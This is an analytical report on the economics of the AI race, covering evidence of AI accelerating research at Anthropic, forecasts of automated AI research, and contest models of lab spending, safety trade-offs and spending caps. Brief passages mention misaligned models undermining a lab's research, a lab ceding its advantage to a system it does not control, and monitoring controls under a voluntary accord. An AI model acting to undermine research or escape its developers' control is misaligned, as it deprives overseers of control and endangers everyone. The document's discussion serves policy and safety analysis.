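The main objection to an intelligence explosion on fixed compute is that labs learn which ideas work by training models, and an AI researcher that thinks faster still has to wait for each run to finish. How serious this objection is depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments.

Suppose a project spends 30 percent of its time waiting for experiments. If AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the project takes 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 of its former time, so it runs 2.7 times as fast. If AI makes everything else a hundred times as fast, the project still runs only 3.3 times as fast.

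Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a more generous model, in which labour and experiment compute matter about equally and the speed of progress rises with the square root of labour. In her model, ten times the labour makes progress 3.2 times as fast, and a hundred times the labour makes it ten times as fast. The two models give nearly the same result for a tenfold increase in labour, so a lab that had seen only that much could hardly tell which model fit its situation.

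Davidson reads the recent evidence similarly. He thinks AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress at one lab without compute becoming a bottleneck. That rules out the strictest version of the objection, which he has heard from economists, that extra labour achieves very little unless compute speeds up too. A compute shortage could still slow progress later, which he always considered the more plausible version. He adds that progress could also slow if many of the best new methods work only in larger training runs.

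Cotra's square-root relationship also makes acceleration harder to achieve. If doubling the AI labour force multiplies research effort by only 1.41, progress accelerates only if r, the return on labour and compute together, is greater than 2. A central guess of 1.2 would be high enough only if it already accounted for the fixed number of chips.

This objection weakens the argument for spending billions less than it seems to. If experiments limit the pace of research, a lab can buy more compute to run them, and the labs with the most chips will gain the most from AI researchers. A shortage of compute makes a sudden explosion less likely, but it also raises the value of each extra chip.

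### How much faster research has become

The most important evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to internal data and staff, and concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably caused most of the speedup and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

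Outsiders can check little of this. The public case relies mainly on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Cotra explains that doubling overall progress would require a very large speed-up for researchers. If better methods and extra training compute each supplied half of the past growth in effective compute, methods alone would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for two to three times. In her model, progress grows with the square root of research labour, so this takes four to nine times the labour. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally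 reported a gain of about 12 times, which is consistent with her estimate, although people are not very good at judging how much a tool helps them.

Earlier surveys found much smaller gains. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey in which users of AI tools typically thought the tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. They reported a threefold gain in speed, but METR expects gains in speed to overstate gains in value.

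Counting code doesn't settle the matter either. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) showed that an eightfold rise in code is consistent with two very different situations. AI may have made coding at least 23 times as fast, while researchers spent the time saved on work that AI helps with less. Or it may have made coding only moderately faster, while the extra code was very useful.

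dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's public chart in several ways and found that other lines fit it about as well. One has a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. dprkay's best guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times normal for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring as a cause, and one favoured an explanation that had nothing to do with AI, which Anthropic redacted. The error bars are also large enough for some of the pattern to be noise.

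One lab therefore seems likely to have become 1.5 to 2 times faster since late 2025, with AI a large part of the cause. By the earlier arithmetic, this is still far from the conditions for a decisive lead. At twice the original speed, a three-month lead gives a ratio of 2 instead of 1.4.

### What the models still do badly

If AI could do nine-tenths of a researcher's work almost instantly, but people still had to do the last tenth, researchers could become at most ten times as fast. Any further speedup would depend on whether models could take over the parts that people still do, such as choosing which question to study.

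Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the results. The models kept improving exponentially on tasks that a computer can check, but did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

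These results are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, where people can supply the judgement and leave the rest to AI. METR also ran these tests on public models, and labs have stronger ones that they haven't released. But the tests do show that AI needs better judgement before it can run the loop alone. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to judgement because nobody can quickly mark a choice of research direction right or wrong.

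### When the loop might close

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect this to happen soon. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. They calculate from METR's report that AI progress is now 1.7 times its historical rate, which is five months ahead of their scenario. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI, even if it could employ the best researchers in the world.

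They estimated this date in several ways. Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the runs that match today's 1.7-fold speed-up, and a later date if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

These forecasts share much of their evidence. Lifland and colleagues name the METR report as their biggest source, so their agreement with it is not independent support. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November had less than a 4 percent chance. They looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. The surprise is a good reason to expect automation sooner, but also a reason to distrust the model's exact dates.

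Davidson has become much more inclined to think that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more inclined to think that progress will then keep accelerating, which he says "could go either way". Even without further acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. For a three-month lead, that gives a ratio between 2 and 2.8.

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote Epoch's 2024 study of research returns, has argued publicly that full automation is decades away. Part of his disagreement with Lifland and colleagues is about what AI would automate. AI could match the best AI researchers years before it can do everything else, because much of AI research is easy to score. Researchers can check whether a new training method lowers the loss, for example. But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will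 arrive before 2028, so their forecasts still differ widely from Erdil's.

A lab has to set its budget without knowing who is right about an intelligence explosion. Say it puts the chance of one in the next few years at one in five. If an explosion would multiply the value of being first many times over, that chance is high enough to affect the budget. But if the lab borrows as though the explosion were certain, it will probably be left with debt and no explosion.

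### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic is often cited as a lab that has bet its business on this loop. On October 26, 2026, it filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists among his main conclusions that "closing the loop" is the company's core business plan, and that the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

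That is Mowshowitz's paraphrase, and the sentences that others quote from the filing make a weaker claim. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research". In that passage, Anthropic warns that misaligned models could undermine this work, but does not say that it would lose without using AI for research.

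Cotra quotes another phrase from early November, that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company's safety policy requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI be a plausible cause. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, reports that the company says its current models have not met the threshold, but Cotra thinks they probably have, based on METR's report.

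The quoted wording is good evidence that Anthropic expects AI to do more of the company's research soon. Mowshowitz's stronger reading may well be a fair summary of the whole document, but investors would learn less from it than it seems. A prospectus has to list the ways a business could fail, and any frontier lab could obviously fail by falling behind competitors that automate their research first. If every lab faces the same danger, they all have a reason to spend, but the danger doesn't improve any one lab's chance of winning.

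### From a research lead to dominance

To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the developer with the best model would still have to turn that lead into power over everyone else before competitors reached the same level.

A lab that is three months ahead with an eightfold advantage first has to keep that advantage to itself. Selling access to its best model would bring in money, but it would also let competitors use the model for their own research and try to copy it, so the lab might have to give up sales just when its costs were highest. It must also protect the model from spies. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights. Whoever stole the model would still need enough chips to run it.

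The lab would also have to trust the model with its research. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to align an AI of this kind. Every week spent checking the model shortens the three-month lead. A leader that skips the checks keeps its lead but may give the advantage to a system it does not control.

The leader would then have to convert its advantage into power. Cyberattacks on rivals would be the easiest to carry out within weeks, because software can act quickly on other software. A better weapon would take longer, because someone has to build and test it, and a new chip factory normally takes years. Better designs and robots could shorten these times, but probably not to three months for a company that starts with offices and data centres. A rival state with nuclear weapons could also threaten retaliation without advanced AI of its own. Military dominance would therefore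 require either a much longer lead or a speed-up so large that three months brought decades of ordinary progress.

Governments could act in the meantime, if they knew what was happening. The US government has already acted against one frontier lab. As Nolan reports, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The dispute has already lasted far longer than three months, so a lab with a three-month lead could not count on a court to protect it in time.

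A government could also take control of the lab or work with it. This would make military dominance more feasible because a state already has an army and factories, but the advantage would then belong largely to the state. Foreign governments could respond with espionage, sabotage or threats.

Labs could also agree to stop. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic favours a pause in AI development only if several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, stop under the same conditions. This requirement makes sense for a lab that believes in the loop, because a leader that paused alone for three months would lose its whole lead. It also makes a pause hard to arrange, since the follower has the most to gain by continuing in secret.

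All of these responses depend on noticing the lead early. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that Anthropic's acceleration shows up only when its unreleased models are included. A rival that watched only public releases could mistake an eightfold gap for a much smaller one until most of the three months had passed.

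## When the chance of winning is worth the spending

A lab deciding whether to spend more can start from a simple test. The extra money is worth spending if

added chance of winning × prize > extra cost

Suppose another $10 billion would raise a lab's chance of winning from 30 to 31 percent. For the spending to be worthwhile, one percent of the prize must be worth at least $10 billion, so the prize must be worth at least $1 trillion. That trillion excludes whatever the lab would earn anyway as a runner-up.

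AGI could plausibly be worth a trillion dollars. Employers around the world pay tens of trillions of dollars a year in wages, and AGI could by definition do much of the intellectual part of that work. The weaker assumption is that spending $10 billion adds one percentage point to the chance of winning. If it adds only a tenth of a point, the prize must be worth $10 trillion to justify the spending. If it adds five points, $200 billion is enough. Nobody has won a race to AGI, so there are no past results to base an estimate on. Two executives who agree about the prize and the cost can still differ fiftyfold in the return they expect, and so disagree about whether the spending makes sense.

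Whether the spending is worthwhile depends on how much it raises a lab's chance of winning, so a lab's confidence that it will win isn't enough to justify it. Extra money raises that chance most in a close race. A lab that is 95 percent sure of winning can gain at most five percentage points, and a lab with no real chance may gain nothing.

Even a bet that passes the test usually won't change who wins. In the example, the $10 billion changes the winner one time in a hundred. A company with large profits elsewhere can make many bets like that, but a company that depends on borrowed money may run out of money before one succeeds.

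### When rivals make the same calculation

The test assumes that rivals keep their spending fixed. They may well not, since they can apply it too. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a way to model such a contest, with lobbyists competing for a government favour as the example. In Tullock's model, a firm's chance of winning is

own effort^s / sum of every firm's effort^s

Here s is the contest sensitivity. If s is 0, effort makes no difference to a firm's chance of winning. If s is 1, each firm's chance equals its share of total effort, as in a raffle where a firm that buys a third of the tickets has a one-in-three chance of winning.

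Corchón's *The theory of contests* solves the case where n equal firms each choose their best budget given what the others spend. Each firm spends s(n − 1)/n² of the prize, where s is the sensitivity. With three firms and a sensitivity of 1, each spends two ninths of the prize, and together they spend two thirds. If the prize is $900 billion, each firm spends $200 billion for a one-in-three chance worth $300 billion, so its expected profit is $100 billion.

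The labs stop at $200 billion each because spending another dollar would add less than a dollar to a lab's expected prize. If one lab added $10 billion, its share of the effort would rise from 200/600 to 210/610, or by 1.09 percentage points, which would add $9.8 billion to its expected prize. If it cut $10 billion instead, its expected prize would fall by about $10.2 billion.

All three labs would be better off spending less. At $100 billion each, they would still have one chance in three, and their expected profits would double. But no lab can bring this about by cutting only its own budget. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the usual argument for racing between countries as a prisoner's dilemma of this kind. In their illustration, a country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do and 0 if it alone holds back. Each country scores higher by racing, whatever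 the other does, but both score higher if neither races than if both do.

Adding competitors raises total spending and lowers each lab's expected profit. At a sensitivity of 1, two equal labs together spend half the prize's value, and five spend four fifths of it. Each lab's expected profit falls from a quarter of the prize with two labs to a ninth with three and a twenty-fifth with five.

Real labs are not equal, and Corchón's formulas for unequal firms show that differences in cost can greatly change a lab's expected profit. Suppose one of the three labs gets the same research effort for half the money, perhaps because it has cheaper chips or better methods. It then has a 60 percent chance of winning the $900 billion prize and an expected profit of $324 billion. Each of its two rivals has a 20 percent chance and an expected profit of $36 billion. If one lab instead pays twice as much as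 each of two equal rivals for the same effort, it should spend nothing.

### When a slightly higher bid wins everything

The argument that a small gain can decide the race depends on a high contest sensitivity. The table shows how higher sensitivity affects three equal labs competing for $900 billion. The second column gives the chance a lab would have of winning if it spent 10 percent more than each rival.

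| Sensitivity | Chance with 10 percent more effort | Each lab spends | Expected profit per lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34.4% | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| 1 | 35.5% | $200 billion | $100 billion |
| 1.5 | 36.6% | $300 billion | 0 |
| Unlimited | 100% | $300 billion on average | 0 |

At a sensitivity of 1.5, equal labs together spend as much as the prize is worth, which leaves no profit. A lab that outspends its rivals by a tenth still loses almost two times in three at that sensitivity, so the whole prize can be spent even when a small lead in spending is far from deciding the winner.

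Economists call the bottom row an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder gets everything. No fixed budget is safe, because if a lab is known to be spending $400 billion, a rival can spend $401 billion and take the prize. The rivals can keep outbidding each other up to $900 billion, where winning yields no profit and it is better to bid nothing. But if everyone else bids nothing, a tiny bid wins. The only stable solution is for each lab to choose its budget at random, so that the others can't exploit it.

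When companies choose their budgets at random, their total spending can exceed the prize. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) proved in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2* that average total spending never does, however strongly spending affects the chance of winning. But in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, the same economists found that total spending in an all-pay auction exceeds the prize about half the time with two bidders and 44 percent of the time with very many. An industry could therefore lose money on the race even if every company chose its budget sensibly.

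This complicates the first argument. High sensitivity makes a small advantage extremely valuable to a lab if its rivals do not respond, but removes the expected profit if equally good rivals do. An investor who believes that a small gain decides who wins therefore needs a reason to think that one lab has an advantage its rivals cannot buy.

Profits recover if the losing labs keep part of the market. Contest models usually give the whole prize to one contestant, an assumption that the economist Dickson thinks fits many real prizes poorly. Suppose each of the three labs is guaranteed $200 billion of the $900 billion market, and the winner gets the remaining $300 billion. At a sensitivity of 1, each lab spends about $67 billion, compared with $200 billion when the winner takes the whole market, and its expected profit rises from $100 billion to $233 billion.

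### Why a lab that is behind keeps bidding

In the Tullock contest, everyone chooses a budget once, but labs can raise theirs whenever a rival does, which creates a different trap. *The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) describes an auction for a dollar bill in which the two highest bidders both pay their bids, but only the highest gets the dollar.

Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) describes a player who has bid 95 cents and has just been outbid at $1. He loses 95 cents if he stops, but only 5 cents if he bids $1.05 and wins. So he bids more than a dollar for a dollar, and then his opponent faces the same choice.

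His decision can be reasonable. Raising his bid costs him another 10 cents and could win him a dollar, so it is worth doing if he thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that his opponent will now give up. The calculation is the same at $5 as at $1, because the money he has already bid is gone whether or not he raises. A series of bids that are each worthwhile can therefore add up to far more than a dollar.

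A lab that has fallen slightly behind can reason the same way. It has already paid for its earlier models, and one more data centre might put it in front.

Shubik recommended playing the dollar auction at a party, when people were in high spirits and not inclined to calculate. Players who do calculate should, on average, pay no more in total than the prize is worth. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) proved this for every equilibrium in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, contrary to Shubik's conjecture. When only two bidders compete, escalation can still reduce their expected gain to zero. Bidders do better in equilibria where a third stays in and the lowest bidder keeps outbidding the other two, because all three then keep some of the surplus.

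A losing lab is also better off than a losing bidder, since it still has a model to sell and chips that can serve customers. But every lab pays for its own research, while only the top two bidders pay in Shubik's auction.

### How luck and distance change the race

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Glenn Loury, 1979) models a patent race in which firms pay for research in advance. A firm that spends more is likely to succeed sooner, but no firm knows when it will succeed. When more firms enter, each spends less, but the invention tends to arrive earlier because they spend more in total. With free entry, they spend more than would be best for society.

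Loury's set-up also helps explain where contest sensitivity comes from. If a firm's chance of a breakthrough in any month is proportional to its research spending, its chance of being first equals its share of the industry's spending, as in a Tullock contest with a sensitivity of 1. Luck keeps the sensitivity low, so a firm that spends half as much as its only rival still gets there first a third of the time. If AGI instead required only a known amount of effective compute, the first lab to reach that amount would always win.

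AI developers can predict pretraining loss, but not how low it must be to reach AGI. A 10 percent advantage in compute is therefore less likely to settle the race than it would be if the required loss were also predictable.

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Christopher Harris and John Vickers, 1987) models a race with many steps in which each firm can see how far the other has got. The leader makes more effort than the follower, and both make more effort as the gap closes. Unlike the trailing bidder in Shubik's auction, a firm that is far behind eases off, because it would have to pay for many steps before it had much chance of winning.

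Both patterns could occur in AI. A lab one month behind may be able to take the lead by spending 20 percent more, so it has good reason to bid again. At the growth rate used earlier, a lab two years behind would need a hundred times its rival's budget to catch up by spending alone. Its investors should not keep paying just because they have already paid a lot.

### Paying with safety

Labs can also move faster by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability score, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster.

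How much safety the teams give up depends on their "enmity", which measures how bad it is for one team if another succeeds. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who builds the AI, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams race with a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's, each chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If two teams have an enmity of only one half, both choose full safety and there is no chance of disaster. This race is therefore safer when the runner-up does not lose everything, just as the Tullock contest costs less when the prize is shared.

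The chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the two hostile teams each know their own capability, and it is also 67 percent if each also knows the other's. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks to win, and so will a leader that knows its rival is close behind.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar race between labs numerically. The race takes place during a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making models more capable and serving customers. Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn before the models become very dangerous. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every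 lab.

When three labs race, each spends half its compute on capability research. The takeoff period then lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a common rule instead sets one research share for all three labs to maximise their joint payoff, each spends only 0.06 percent of its compute on capability research. The period then lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 percent. If the rule may delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, the period lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47 percent.

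The labs differ from the common rule in what they count as the cost and benefit of waiting a month. Gan adds up the monthly danger of catastrophe over the whole period and asks how far an extra month must reduce this total before a lab will accept the delay. For a racing lab, the required reduction is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds. Gan sets π, the contested prize's share of the labs' total value, at one half.

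Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough to justify waiting, because the labs lose only the discount rate by waiting. Racing labs need 0.75 percent even without a contest, because each counts only a third of the danger it adds. The contest adds another 7.5 percent, for a total of about 8.3 percent, because a lab that waits alone loses some of its chance of winning. The common rule avoids this loss because all three labs wait together and one of them still gets the prize.

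Gan worked backwards from an assumption to find κ rather than measuring it, so these results are not independent evidence that AI is a winner-takes-all race. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research, then looked for the sensitivity κ that would make them do so. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project.

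The fitted sensitivity is also mild, at 0.075 per month, so a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. In a nearly winner-takes-all race, a year's lead would make victory almost certain.

The fit also depends heavily on the assumed chance of catastrophe. In Gan's alternative case, where that chance is 25 percent, racing labs accept a month of delay for a reduction of only 1.7 percent. By Gan's formula, this implies a sensitivity of about 0.01 per month, so a lab a year ahead of two rivals level with each other would win about 36 percent of the time. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, no sensitivity produces the assumed behaviour, because labs would race harder than that even if speed had no effect on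 who won.

Gan's model also leaves out the two amounts that matter most to an investor. Labs do not choose how much compute to buy, because each lab's compute doubles every six months whatever it does, and their payoffs do not include income from customers. The model is about how labs divide their chips between uses, so it cannot show whether they should borrow to buy more chips.

Still, we can combine Gan's formula for the odds with the earlier estimate that adding $20 billion to a $100 billion budget buys roughly a month. The table shows how large a prize a lab needs to break even on that $20 billion if it starts level with two rivals who do not respond.

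| What a month's lead does to the odds against each rival | Chance of winning | Prize needed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies them by 1.01 (Gan's 25 percent case) | 33.6% | $9.2 trillion |
| Multiplies them by 1.08 (Gan's 75 percent case) | 35.0% | $1.2 trillion |
| Doubles them | 50% | $120 billion |
| Multiplies them by 10 | 83% | $40 billion |

The prize needed to justify spending on the same one-month lead therefore ranges from $40 billion to more than $9 trillion. A lab that says its spending is obviously worthwhile is making assumptions close to those at the bottom of the table, while the assumptions nearer the top fit a lab that expects its customers to switch easily to a later model. If both rivals also add $20 billion, nobody gains a lead and no prize is large enough to justify the spending.

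### Investing at an expected loss

A race can also push participants into a bet they expect to lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region".

Tan's model has two players, either of which can deploy AGI. The one that does so becomes the leader and pays an investment cost I. With probability π, which here means the chance that the AGI is safe, the leader gets a prize V. Otherwise, both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. If the follower receives a share S of the prize, the expected payoffs are

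leader = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The loss from catastrophe is the same whether a player leads or follows, so however large it is, it gives neither player a reason to let the other go first.

Suppose the AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the investment costs 100, a catastrophe costs each player 1,000, and the winner takes everything. If the prize is 250, the leader's expected payoff is 200 − 200 − 100, a loss of 100, while the follower expects to lose 200. Each player would rather lead, even though leading loses money on average. This is true for any prize between 125 and 375. A worse catastrophe widens the range because it raises the prize needed for the leader to break even, but not the prize needed to make leading better than following.

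The expected loss comes entirely from the catastrophe. Without it (D = 0), a player prefers leading only when the leader at least breaks even. Tan's result therefore doesn't show that competition for AGI forces companies to sell at a commercial loss. Tan also models competition between two states and assumes that the winner dominates the loser completely.

The cancellation also assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys. If neither deploys, both get zero, which in the example is better than leading or following. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way. In a 2025 RAND report, Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon examined the decision before a race begins and found that both sides can hold back if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country can affect whether its opponent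 races, so it should not treat the opponent's choice as fixed.

Tan's main remedy is to share the prize. In the example, if the follower is guaranteed 40 percent of the prize, neither player wants to lead until the prize reaches 625, which is also where the two players together expect to break even. If the prize were split equally, neither would pay the investment cost just to get ahead. Tan suggests a "windfall clause", an agreement to redistribute the profits of AGI afterwards.

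Tan also considers requiring the leader to put down a deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from the catastrophe to remove the problem entirely, and Tan concedes that nobody could pay that much. A smaller deposit would still make a player somewhat less eager to go first.

### A limit that binds every lab

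A shared spending limit changes the expected-value test because each lab can spend less without giving its rivals a lead. In the Tullock example with a $900 billion prize, capping each of the three labs at $100 billion leaves their chances of winning unchanged and doubles each lab's expected profit to $200 billion.

The cap needs enforcement, because labs would be most tempted to break an unenforced promise when the prize looked largest. If one lab secretly spends $224 billion while the others obey, it has a 53 percent chance of winning and an expected profit of about $250 billion. If inspectors would catch it half the time, the penalty must exceed about $100 billion to deter it.

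A lab that holds back alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. In Gan's model, if a single lab cuts its capability research to the level the rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement the rule would bring if it bound all three labs.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise that limit in stages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). To pass each stage, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

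If such a limit were binding, it would reduce the value of a short lead. If a lab reached the limit a month early and then spent three months proving its safeguards, both rivals could catch up before the next stage opened, and the extra $20 billion the lab spent to gain that month would have achieved very little. But if each lab could move on as soon as its own safeguards passed, labs would compete to pass first, and spending on safety could help them win.

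The effect also depends on what the limit measures. OpenAI suggested using pretraining loss. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4, offering to work with OpenAI but arguing that this measure is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. A lab could stay under the limit and keep racing by spending on reinforcement learning instead. A limit therefore reduces the incentive to overspend only if it covers every important way to buy a lead.

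The agreement that labs have signed, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does not limit the speed of AI development. It is dated September 29, 2026, and was signed by the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. According to Gan, each company promises to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties.

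Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up, but that it could make the race safer. If the audits led every lab to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75 to 54 percent. It would not fall further because the labs would also raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute, leaving nothing for customers. If the labs spent 25 percent on safety and also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4 percent.

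Competition law complicates any stronger agreement, since rivals that agree to develop products more slowly may look like a cartel. Gan thinks regulators could treat rules on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim an exemption would be harmless.

According to Tan, inspections would help most while every lab was still far from AGI, because each could see that it had time to be careful. Near the end they could do harm, because a lab that learned its rival was about to finish might rush out an unsafe system rather than lose. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a shared prize, so that the lab in second place has something to lose by breaking the agreement.

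## How long leads last and how followers catch up

Since GPT-4, no model has kept first place for 100 days. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI ranks it as the most capable public model for the next 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. From then until June 2026, 17 models reached the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index and stayed there for a median of about seven weeks.

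However, this count treats each model separately, and labs often overtake their own models. OpenAI led for 194 days from September 2024, first with o1-mini and then with o1. It led again for about seven months from April 2025, with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in turn.

In a race between companies, the time another company took to beat the leader's score matters more. The table shows this time for five leading models, calculated from Epoch AI's scores and release dates.

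| Leading model | First model from another company to beat it | Days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI), March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 |
| o1 (OpenAI), December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 98 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI), August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google), November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI), December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |

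Some of these margins are tiny. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, far less than the index's margin of error. The longer leads also correspond to modest differences in compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as in the earlier calculations, a little under twice its rival's effective compute would give a lab a 100-day lead.

### The gaps in late 2026

The leading US labs were almost level in autumn 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so a two-point lead equals less than two months of progress.

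Even that gap may not be real, because Epoch recalculates the index as it adds results. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) scored Fable 5.1 at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and just behind GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which tied for first place. Similarly, ProPakistani reported in June that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, but Epoch AI's later figures put GPT-5.5 Pro 0.3 points ahead.

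Which model leads also depends on the task. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. By November, both companies had replaced these models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists their successors as the top two on the index.

The gap to the best open-weight models is larger. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by counting back to the day a public proprietary model first matched an open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

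A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Earlier releases had lags of 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3), with no clear trend.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up once the older closed model was no longer significantly better. When the open-weight model had to score higher, the average lag was six months.

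The measured lag also depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a much longer lag on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers of open-weight models may be tuning them more heavily to public tests.

| Comparison | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, December 3, 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
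| Best US open-weight model, December 3, 2026 | Raschka | 177 days |
| Open-weight models, average for January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 or 6 months |
| Open-weight models, cybersecurity, October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart | 6 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models, public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Open-weight models, private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |
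| Chinese models, average for 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months |

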